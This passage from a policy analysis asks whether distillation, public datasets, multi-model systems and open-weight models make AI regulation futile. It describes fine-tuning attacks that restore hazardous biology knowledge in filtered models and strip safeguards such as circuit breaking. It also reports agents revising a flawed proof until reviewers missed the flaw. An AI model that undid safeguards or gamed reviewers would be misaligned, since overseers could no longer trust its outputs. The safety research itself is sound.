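A regulator should therefore want tests that the student's developer couldn't have prepared for, across a wider range of tasks, before accepting that a copy equals the original. A regulator could also underestimate a copy, because someone who wants a model for a single harmful purpose doesn't need it to match the teacher at anything else, and the experiments found that single skills transfer best. But those experiments covered mathematics, coding, science and factual questions. Finding and exploiting a flaw in real software takes a long series of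 steps with tools, and a good score on short questions is weak evidence that a student can do that.

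## What public datasets make possible

A developer needs access to a closed model to distil it, and the owner can sometimes cut that access off. But once someone has published the model's answers in a public dataset, other developers can train on them without needing access from the owner. Public data also provides much of the text for pre-training.

### Three kinds of public data

The largest public datasets contain text for pre-training, mostly from the web. *Dolma* (2024) describes an early one from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), with 3 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, Dolma 3, which has about 6 trillion tokens drawn from a pool of 9 trillion. The chip company NVIDIA offers Nemotron-CC, a collection of similar size that it filtered from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

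Open post-training sets are much smaller. They contain instructions with good answers, written reasoning, or tasks for reinforcement learning. One, OpenResearcher, contains records of a model answering research questions by searching 15 million web documents, opening pages and looking for evidence.

Specialist scientific datasets cover a single field in depth. The WMDP-Bio corpus, for example, contains papers on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Researchers use it as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.

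| Kind of data | Example | Size | Terms | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | Nemotron-CC, versions 2 and 2.1 | 9.1 trillion tokens | Permissive licence for training models | NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| Post-training set | OpenResearcher | Over 97,000 research sessions | Mixed; about 21,700 sessions cleared for commercial use | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| Specialist scientific data | WMDP-Bio corpus | 24,453 documents | Researchers must apply for access | Filters for hazardous text, and tests of safeguards |

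Some "public" datasets can't be downloaded anonymously. NVIDIA (2026) says on the model's information page that users need approval for much of its code, mathematics and multilingual data. The three kinds also overlap. NVIDIA's pre-training data includes about 416 billion tokens that two smaller models, from Alibaba and Mistral, generated from Common Crawl pages.

### How one act of distillation serves many developers

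Open post-training sets matter most to the claim that regulation is futile, because many of them contain other models' outputs. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report on a model released that June, gives an unusually full account of where such data comes from:

| Subject | Teacher model | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, excluding proofs | DeepSeek-V3.2 and a variant of it | 3.7 million |
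| Competitive programming | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 3.5 million |
| Work in a computer's command line | DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 370,000 |
| Web research | gpt-oss-120b, through OpenResearcher | about 21,700 |
| Repairing software | MiniMax-M2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder | not stated |
| Conversation | Z.ai's GLM-5 | not stated |

All these teachers are open-weight models, so NVIDIA could run them itself. It has published large parts of the resulting data, so a later developer can train on millions of DeepSeek's solutions without running a DeepSeek model or paying for the computing that produced them. The mathematics examples alone are more than four times as numerous as all the examples DeepSeek used to train its R1 students.

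OpenResearcher shows how the same outputs pass from one developer to another. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, and a group of researchers used it to generate research sessions, which they released. NVIDIA removed the sessions whose sources it couldn't use commercially and trained on the rest without generating anything new.

Public datasets also spread outputs from closed models. In Interconnects, Lambert says Ai2's Olmo models are distilled from a mix of open and closed models. Ai2 publishes its post-training data along with the models. Lambert says the closed providers have mostly not enforced their ban on using outputs to build competing products. Before the recent disputes with Chinese companies, he knew of only one prominent case in which a provider restricted a company's accounts.

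Reuse also makes it hard to tell where a model's capabilities came from. Anthropic accuses MiniMax of distilling Claude, and NVIDIA used MiniMax models as teachers. If the accusation is right, some of Claude's output may have reached an American open-weight model through a Chinese one, although nobody has measured how much. CNAS warns that once one Chinese company absorbs an American model's abilities, other Chinese developers can freely distil from it. Distillation can also pass on unwanted traits. NVIDIA found that some teachers' answers promoted nationalistic narratives or favoured particular political entities, and it used keyword filters to remove them.

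A rule against fraudulent accounts can stop the first collector, but it does little about people who download the data afterwards. Still, a published dataset can't do everything a running teacher model can. For the last main stage of Nemotron 3 Ultra's training, NVIDIA trained more than ten specialised teachers and used them for on-policy distillation. A developer who wants to do the same needs working teachers and the chips to run them.

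### What shared data does for developers with little of their own

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, provide a simple model of what happens when developers can do more with less data. They treat a system's performance as a function f(d) of the amount of training data, d. More data always improves performance, but beyond some point each addition helps less than the one before. An improvement in data efficiency can work like an addition or a multiplication:

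f_new(d) = f(d + c), where c > 0

f_new(d) = f(a × d), where a > 1

Adding c is like giving every developer the same extra data. Multiplying by a increases the effective amount of data each developer already has, so those with more data gain more.

A public corpus narrows the relative gap between small and large developers because it adds the same amount of data to what each already has. Suppose a start-up has 10 billion tokens of its own and a large company has 3 trillion, or 300 times as much. If both add the 9.1 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC, the company has only about a third more data than the start-up.

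Under the model, developers with little data will reach any given level of performance more easily and can work in fields where data is scarce or expensive, such as medical testing and robotics. Some of the new users will be malicious. Tucker and colleagues give the example of a system that could make a deepfake from as few as 32 video frames, whereas most people could not have used one that needed thousands of hours of footage. They add that defenders also get better tools, so the net effect on misuse depends on the field.

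They are more doubtful that small developers will catch up commercially. A company with more customers earns more from the same improvement. Small gains near the limit of performance can also be valuable. A system that succeeds 99% of the time completes 99 tasks on average before its first error, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time completes 999.

The model leaves out the cost of computing. This is a serious omission because a start-up that downloads 9 trillion tokens still has to pay to train on them. Better algorithms can reduce the need for both data and computing. Ai2 claimed significant gains in data and compute efficiency for Olmo Hybrid, a fully open model with 7 billion parameters that it released in March 2026.

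### Filtering hazardous text out of training data

If models learn dangerous facts from a small part of their training data, developers might keep control by removing that part. This would be especially useful for open-weight models, because users can remove a refusal more easily than they can add knowledge the model never had.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They listed key terms from the WMDP-Bio corpus and flagged documents containing at least two of them. The stricter of their two filters discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pre-training set. The other filter used a small classifier in the final stage of training to keep flagged documents that were probably harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

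The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of hazardous biology, in which they had to judge each possible answer separately, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by training them on the WMDP-Bio documents for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. Safeguards added after pre-training usually fail within several hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models remained substantially resistant to it. The effect of filtering also lasted through further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading post-training safeguard.

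The filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the relevant text. The models were also small, and the researchers tested them with multiple-choice questions about proxy knowledge, which is very different from giving practical help with a weapon.

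The attack also needed little computing power. It took about 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good data is the more likely obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. A capable enough unfiltered model might write such material for much less, but their attacks used scientific papers, so they don't show how well model-written data would work.

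Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. In two studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, removing toxic or otherwise harmful text sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Cyber skills may also be hard to filter out because they overlap heavily with ordinary programming. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro still did well on a cyber benchmark after the company removed cyber-related data from its training.

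Each developer also decides whether to filter its training data. A law could require filtering, but one capable open-weight model trained on unfiltered data would give users an alternative.

### Restricting biological data

Restricting the most dangerous biological datasets at their source would affect every developer, including those who don't want to filter their training data. The main reason to think this could work is that such data is expensive to make. An attacker who had a model and chips but couldn't get the right data would need expert help to assemble that data.

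Researchers already restrict access to some data themselves. The WMDP-Bio corpus requires registration, and O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release the documents that their filters had removed. President Biden's 2023 order also treated biological data as a special case, setting a much lower reporting threshold for models trained primarily on it.

It is too late to restrict much of the existing literature. NVIDIA lists PubMed abstracts, bioRxiv preprints and open-access medical papers among its training sources, and other developers also have copies. A broad rule would also restrict a lot of harmless science. In the final training stage of the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, the keyword list flagged 9.4% of documents, and the classifier then cleared nearly half of those. Restrictions are more likely to work on new data that is narrow, expensive to produce and not yet widely copied, such as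 experimental results on what makes a virus more transmissible.

### Whether public data is still enough

Others answer the futility claim by arguing that public data matters less than it used to. On this view, frontier developers now gain most from material they don't share, such as problems written by paid experts and training environments where models practise long tasks. CNAS says some reasoning and specialist abilities, including in software engineering, can't be reproduced from public data.

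NVIDIA's purchases support this to some extent, because the company publishes most of its training data but still found it worthwhile to buy more. It worked with data vendors on questions that take 50 to 100 web searches to answer. Its list of private data from other companies includes programming problems from HackerRank and search tasks made with Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

But public material still produces large gains. NVIDIA took public court opinions, regulations and contracts, and used Alibaba's open-weight models to turn much of this material into summaries and questions. When it added the result to a smaller model's pre-training data, the model's average score on LegalBench, a set of legal tasks, rose from 64.6 to 74.7. Some of the new data imitated the benchmark's tasks, so the gain in general legal ability was probably smaller. NVIDIA also releases reinforcement learning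 environments, which makes it harder for frontier developers to keep that advantage to themselves.

Fully open models, whose developers publish the training data as well as the weights, give a more direct test. Ettinger and colleagues compare Olmo 3.1 Think, which has 32 billion parameters, with Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size. Olmo scored higher on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition (78.1% to 70.9%) but lower on GPQA's science questions (57.5% to 67.3%). Public data seems to have been enough for competition mathematics at this size, but a clear gap remained in science.

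Nemotron 3 Ultra is much larger and comes closer to the best open-weight models, but its training data was partly private, so its scores don't show what public data alone can achieve. NVIDIA reports a score of 56.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a command line, compared with 67.2% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. On GDPVal, a benchmark of professional tasks, it scored 46.7% and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 54.7%. Digital Applied's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), an agency's blog post, puts the model six points behind Kimi K2.6 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.

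Neither Ai2's main results table nor NVIDIA's headline charts include a closed model. They show how close mostly public data can bring a developer to the best open-weight models, but they don't measure any further gap between those models and the best closed ones.

The cost of getting that far can be modest. Ai2 produced the first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think in about 56 days on 1,024 NVIDIA H100 chips. Ettinger and colleagues value that computing time at $2.75 million at market rates. That figure excludes the research behind the method and the further training that produced version 3.1. By the usual rule of thumb, pre-training took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Olmo and 6.6 × 10²⁴ for Nemotron 3 Ultra, both far below the 10²⁶ threshold in the 2023 executive order.

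## What combining several models adds

Combining models requires no training, whereas distillation and public data help a developer train a new model. One person can write a program that sends work to several existing models and puts their answers together, and the resulting system sometimes does better than any of them alone.

In *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again*, Andrew Trask concludes from this that no single model will ever again be the most capable system. He argues that whenever a company releases a stronger model, a network of models can include it and become stronger still. He says that within 24 hours of the US government banning Anthropic's Fable, users could get better results by combining other models. He therefore thinks that neither a company nor a country can keep control of the frontier. Whether the evidence supports him depends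 on how a system combines its models and what it uses them for.

### Routing each question to one model

The simplest multi-model system has a router, a program that reads each request and picks one model to answer it. Such a system can outperform its best single model because models have different strengths. Suppose one model answers 90% of law questions and 60% of programming questions correctly, and another does the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each model scores 75%, but a router that sends every question to the stronger model for that subject scores 90%.

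Real models have different strengths. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) finds that different models led on different tasks in 2026 and that simple routing picks the best one for each task. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compares models on a cyber defence task with five stages, from identifying an attacker's technique to writing rules that detect it. Six models led or tied for the lead on at least one stage, and only one led on two. The paper suggests routing each stage to the best model but doesn't test this.

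A router can also save money. In *AgentFloor* (2026), the small open-weight model gemma4:26b and OpenAI's GPT-5 each completed about 60% of attempts at 30 tasks that required tools. Each success cost $0.0022 with the small model on a desktop Mac and $0.0327 with GPT-5. On a rented data-centre chip, the small model still cost about a third as much as GPT-5. A product could send routine work to the small model and pay for a stronger one only when necessary.

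But a router only chooses which model answers. If none of the models can solve a problem, the router can't either, and a router that often chooses badly will do worse than the best model would alone.

### Choosing or merging several answers

A more expensive design is to ask several models the same question, or ask one model several times, and then select or merge the answers. The simplest way to select an answer is by majority vote, which works well if the models make different mistakes.

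Suppose three models each get 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three models are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

Now suppose that a fifth of the questions fool all three models. Each still gets 70% right overall, because it is right on 87.5% of the remaining questions (0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7), and its errors on those are independent. The majority is then right on

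0.8 × (0.875³ + 3 × 0.875² × 0.125) ≈ 0.8 × 0.957 = 76.6%

The difference grows as more models vote:

| Models voting | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, a fifth of questions fool every model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 79.9% |

A vote among enough models would be right almost every time if their errors were independent, but its accuracy can never exceed 80% if they share errors. Voting also lowers accuracy on questions that most models get wrong. If three independent models are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

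Current models probably share many errors, because developers often train them on the same public data and on other models' outputs. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on cancer treatment decisions. Three pairs of open-weight models reached the same verdict in about 78% to 80% of comparisons. That figure includes agreement on correct verdicts, so it is only indirect evidence of shared errors. Still, a vote among models that agree this often can't change many answers.

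A model that reads the candidate answers and judges them can do better than a vote. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that an independent researcher built to solve visual puzzles. Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and has two guesses at applying it to a new grid. The system produces up to 29 candidate answers with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Some candidates come from a text version of the puzzle, some from an image, and some from a program that a model writes to carry out the rule. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read the reasoning behind all the candidates together and choose among them.

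In February 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, announced that the system had scored 72.9% on puzzles it keeps off the public internet, at $38.99 per task. The best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had scored 54.2% at $15.72 per task. On a public set of 167 test grids, Land found that the judges recovered seven correct answers that a majority vote would have missed. In one case, 12 candidates gave the same wrong answer, eight gave another, and only one was right.

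The judges still missed many correct answers. At least one candidate was correct on 86% of the grids, but the system got only 77% right. One failure involved an error shared by every model, as in the voting example. The early candidates all made the same simplifying assumption, and the system treated their agreement as a sign that the puzzle was easy and stopped searching.

Checking is most useful when it costs much less than producing an answer. Judging made up 13% of the cost of Land's system. In one test in *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.8% when the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 criticised its answers and 97.2% when Opus criticised its own. Using Haiku as the critic was also cheaper. But a strong critic didn't make up for a weak answerer. The score was 73.3% when Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 answered and Opus criticised.

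Some systems merge several models' answers instead of choosing one. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models through one interface, offers a product that does this, and Trask relies heavily on its results. In *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, Thomas reports the company's own test on 100 research tasks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 together scored 69.0%, compared with 65.3% for Fable alone. A panel of Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 64.7% at half Fable's cost, although the closed model Claude Opus 4.8 merged the panel's answers.

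Much of the gain came from running a model again and merging the answers, not from using different models. Opus 4.8 scored 58.8% alone and 65.5% when the system ran it twice and had it merge its own answers. *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026) describes an earlier version of the test, whose results also contradict Trask's prediction that adding more models would keep raising the score. A panel of two frontier models scored 66.0%, and adding a third brought the score to 65.9%.

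The size of the gain is also uncertain. DeepSeek V4 Pro alone scored 40.6% in the May test and 60.3% in June, so the cheap panel's lead over its best member shrank from about 22 points to about four. Thomas says the product is not a drop-in replacement for Fable and that the benchmark has no long tasks, which are Fable's strength. LiteLLM's *Model Fusion*, another vendor's test, covers practical computing work. Its panel of three models completed 14 of 21 tasks and Fable alone completed nine, but with so few tasks, chance could explain much of the difference.

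### One model directing others

Voting and merging suit questions that a model can answer in one go. For a long project, one model can divide up the work, assign the parts and review the results. This helps when the parts need different skills, or when a single model would lose track of the whole project.

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Google DeepMind. A project coordinator agrees on goals with the user and gives each goal to a lower-level coordinator, which calls on agents to search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. Reviewer agents check the results for errors. The coordinators and agents are all standard Gemini models with no special training.

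Epoch AI tested the co-mathematician on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It solved 23 of 48, or 48%, including three that no earlier system had solved. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind many of its agents, had scored 19%. But the co-mathematician had up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit, while Epoch AI's usual tests set a strict one. Zheng and colleagues say their system probably cost more to run than those it beat. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from dividing the work among agents and how much came from the extra computing.

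Review among models can also fail. Zheng and colleagues saw agents revise a flawed proof until the reviewers could no longer find the flaw that remained. In other cases the agents and reviewers never agreed, and the reasoning got worse with every round. Designing a structure for the agents may not help much either. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), a study of systems with 16 agents, claims in its full title that self-organising agents outperform designed structures.

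### The program around the model

Every one of these systems needs a harness, a program that feeds the models information, runs their tools and stores their notes. A harness can greatly improve the results of even a single model, because a model that can run code doesn't have to do long calculations in words, and one with a memory doesn't have to rediscover what it has already learned.

ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark from ARC Prize, has a model play simple games without telling it the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model in two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other uses features OpenAI designed for its models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

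| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The costs are for a full run of the benchmark. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning effort set to "none" in OpenAI's harness beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. OpenAI's harness was also cheaper, because the model didn't have to repeat earlier work. OpenAI had seen a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes that improvement to the same two features.

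Astra reached 99.9% without help from any other model, so the result isn't evidence that combining models helps. It also doesn't show that a clever harness can make any model this good, because OpenAI built Astra to work with these features, and the standard harness may have hidden some of its ability.

Harnesses matter in commercial work too. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial analysis, the best system used a specialised harness and met 56% of the grading criteria, while the best model in a general open-source harness met 49.2%. But adding components to a harness doesn't always help. ARC Prize describes a prize-winning ARC-AGI-3 entry, based on ARC Prize's template for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, that scored highest with all its extra components turned off.

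### Systems built only from open-weight models

Combining closed models isn't enough to make regulation futile, because the models' owners can cut off access. A reader of Trask's article raised this objection, asking what would happen if closed providers prohibited customers from blending their models with others. Land's system used only closed models, and each of OpenRouter's panels included at least one. Systems that contain only open-weight models don't have this weakness.

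Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, built a system from several copies of DeepSeek V3.2 and tested it on an older and easier set of grid puzzles. The model solved 15.5% of the puzzles when it answered directly. The researchers then had five copies study the examples and describe the pattern in words. Another copy read the descriptions and wrote a program to apply the pattern, which the system tested on the examples. This raised the score to 57.5%, at $0.25 per task. The score reached 67.25%, at $0.62 per task, when the copy writing the program could also send others back to look for a new pattern.

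This system can check a program easily and exactly by testing whether it reproduces the example grids, but few real tasks allow such a check. The researchers had also switched off the model's built-in reasoning mode, so part of the gain may only make up for its absence. They used public puzzles, which the model could have seen in training. Land's system of closed models scored 94.5% on non-public puzzles from the same benchmark, at $11.40 per task.

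In other studies, open-weight systems cost less than closed ones and performed fairly close to them. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, a group of 16 agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 reached 95% of the quality of a group running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, at about one twenty-fourth of the cost. In *FrontierFinance*, the open-weight Kimi K3 met 46.4% of the criteria at $0.90 per query, and Claude Fable 5 met 49.2% at $4.06 in the same harness.

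The gap between closed and open-weight models is larger on harder and longer work. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) gives models in standard coding harnesses six tasks from AI development, including pre-training and post-training a model. Closed models averaged 1.01 on its index, and open-weight models averaged 0.53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human baseline on every task. Anyone can use these harnesses, so a lack of surrounding software doesn't explain the gap.

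### What the gains cost and how long they last

Combining models adds nothing to any model's training compute, but it uses inference compute, the computing needed to run models, every time someone uses the system. Land's system cost about 20 times as much per task as GPT-5.2 at its highest ordinary setting, which scored 52.9% for $1.90. A thousand puzzles would cost about $39,000 instead of $1,900. That is too expensive for many everyday products, and serving millions of users this way would take a very large supply of chips. But about $39 per puzzle is little money for someone who needs only a few good answers, so the cost of inference limits mass use much more than it limits a determined individual.

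Multi-model systems have also held their lead over single models only briefly. Land submitted his system in December 2025, and ARC Prize announced the result on 3 February 2026. Days later, Google's upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%. Deep Think also uses a lot of computing on each question, and an earlier version had cost $77.16 per task, but Google's customers could now buy a better result as a finished product. The co-mathematician scored 48% in May 2026, and in September OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had corrected the problem set in the meantime, so the two scores aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is far too large for the corrections to change which system did better.

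Trask could correctly reply that someone can always add the newest model to a network, and a network that sends every question to its best member will at least match that member. It may not do much better, though, and Land expects the gap between a combined system and its best member to narrow as models improve. A network that depends on the newest closed model is also no use to people who can't access that model.

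Combining models therefore seems to make a capability available a few months earlier on some tasks, mainly those where someone can check the answers. This shortens the delay that regulators can count on. Whoever trains the strongest model still has an advantage, because they can use the same methods.

### Assessing models one at a time

Testing a model on its own gives a lower bound on what people will be able to do with it. An official who saw only Astra's 62.7% would have badly underestimated it. Comparisons can also mislead when the harnesses differ. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the standard harness. The length of a test matters too. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, the leading open-weight and closed models were indistinguishable at the benchmark's usual limit of 70 messages, and their true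 order became clearer only with more messages. A rule that requires testing should therefore make evaluators state the harness, the number of attempts and the money spent, and repeat the test when better harnesses appear.

Training compute does not measure these gains. In an article published jointly with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes a Claude model much better at programming by connecting it to tools and databases. Epoch AI suggests that lawmakers could regulate applications or whole organisations as well as models. It still expects frontier capabilities to appear first where developers spend the most on compute, so a compute threshold could help officials decide which models to examine, even if it predicts their abilities poorly.

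Researchers have found that people can combine models that are each judged safe on their own for harmful ends. Evaluators can't test every combination, because 20 models make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, without counting the choice of tools. They could instead test each new model together with the best models already available and measure how much it adds. Approvals would then need periodic review, since a later release can make an older model more useful to someone with bad intentions.

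A rule that exempts small models from all scrutiny is the most vulnerable to combining models, because a system made of exempt models may do what regulators expected only from a large one. Whether the law treats such a system as a model depends on its definitions. Rules for the largest models lose less of their effect, because in the tests described here, a system's results still depended heavily on how good its members were. Assessing the strongest new model therefore remains the best early warning of what combinations will soon be able to do.

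## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The owner of a closed model can cut off users who copy its answers or combine it with other models. Nobody can do that once a model's weights are public, so the claim that AI regulation is ineffective depends heavily on how soon open-weight models match closed ones. In 2026, the best open-weight models usually reached a given level of general ability two to six months after closed models did. For cyber skills, the lag was about four to seven months. These estimates vary with the test and with how researchers calculate the lag.

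### Counting the months

To measure the lag, a researcher needs an index that gives many models comparable scores. They pick a score, find when a closed model first reached it and when an open-weight model did, and count the time between. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one such score. These figures come from a table that Epoch AI published in May 2026:

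| Release date | Model | Type | ECI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Closed | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 153.5 | 150.8–161.4 |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |
| 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Open-weight | 149.9 | 147.6–157.1 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

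GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025. Among open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 fell short of that score, GLM-5.1 missed it by less than a tenth of a point, and Kimi K2.6 passed it on 20 April 2026, a lag of 256 days, or just over eight months.

The gap is shorter when counted backwards from the open-weight model. The first closed model listed with a score at least as high as Kimi K2.6's is Gemini 3 Pro, which came out 153 days (five months) earlier. The forward count is longer because Kimi K2.6 scored higher than GPT-5. The backward count is shorter because it treats Kimi K2.6 as equal to Gemini 3 Pro, which scored almost two points higher.

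The scores are also uncertain. At the bottom of its interval, Kimi K2.6 would score below GPT-5, and at the top it would beat every closed model listed before it. The order is probably less uncertain than the intervals imply, because all five stretch further up than down, which suggests that the models share much of the error.

Counting back to when a closed model first reached the same score doesn't measure how far the frontier has moved since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in June 2026. GPT-5.4 had reached that level only 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. The count also measures the lag when it is smallest, on the day the open-weight model comes out. After that, the lag grows until a better open-weight model appears.

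### Estimates of general ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points. Its next estimate, in Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), was four months, or 8 points, for January to May 2026. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Quantifies the Open vs. Closed AI Gap* reports a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points for the later figure, so the one-point rise is weak evidence that the gap widened. Points also don't convert consistently into months. Edwards and Emberson compare the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

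Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, avoids another problem by using a frozen version of an Artificial Analysis index, because later versions change the tests. For each major open-weight model, he finds the day its developer published the weights and then looks for the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his work, gives these lags:

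| Open-weight model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, it matched Claude Fable 5.1. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, but by then it trailed closed models by 93 days. It scored 337 points, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model.

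The US government's estimate of the gap is longer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability from the tasks it solves. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance of success to about 91%. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Its general ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier.

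### Estimates of cyber ability

AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, for its July 2026 comparison. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. Some tasks suited a technical person with little security knowledge, while others required more than ten years' experience. AISI also used cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

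On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a gap of just under seven months. DeepSeek's model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading cyber model even when new. AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro.

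The gap in cyber skills had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for models released between January and September 2025. AISI gives less weight to the ranges because it has few of them, and it warns that these results don't support inferences about other abilities. The results also can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

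More recent figures don't show the gap closing further. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on a cyber version of the ECI in October 2026, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap between Chinese and American models could grow to nine months, compared with Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months. It cited tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and stronger defences against distillation. Chinese developers could still find ways round both obstacles.

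### How the measurements mislead

Researchers have measured GLM-5.2 in enough ways to show how much the choice of test matters:

| Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI's cyber benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| CAISI's overall measure | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
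| AISI's cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

Some popular benchmarks have become too easy to separate the leading models. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on competition mathematics problems and Mythos Preview 99.5%. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, they scored 91.4% and 92.9%. But on PortBench, a private test in which models translate whole programs into another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. A developer can't train on a private test or on another model's answers to it. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but on CAISI's own uncontaminated software benchmark it was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

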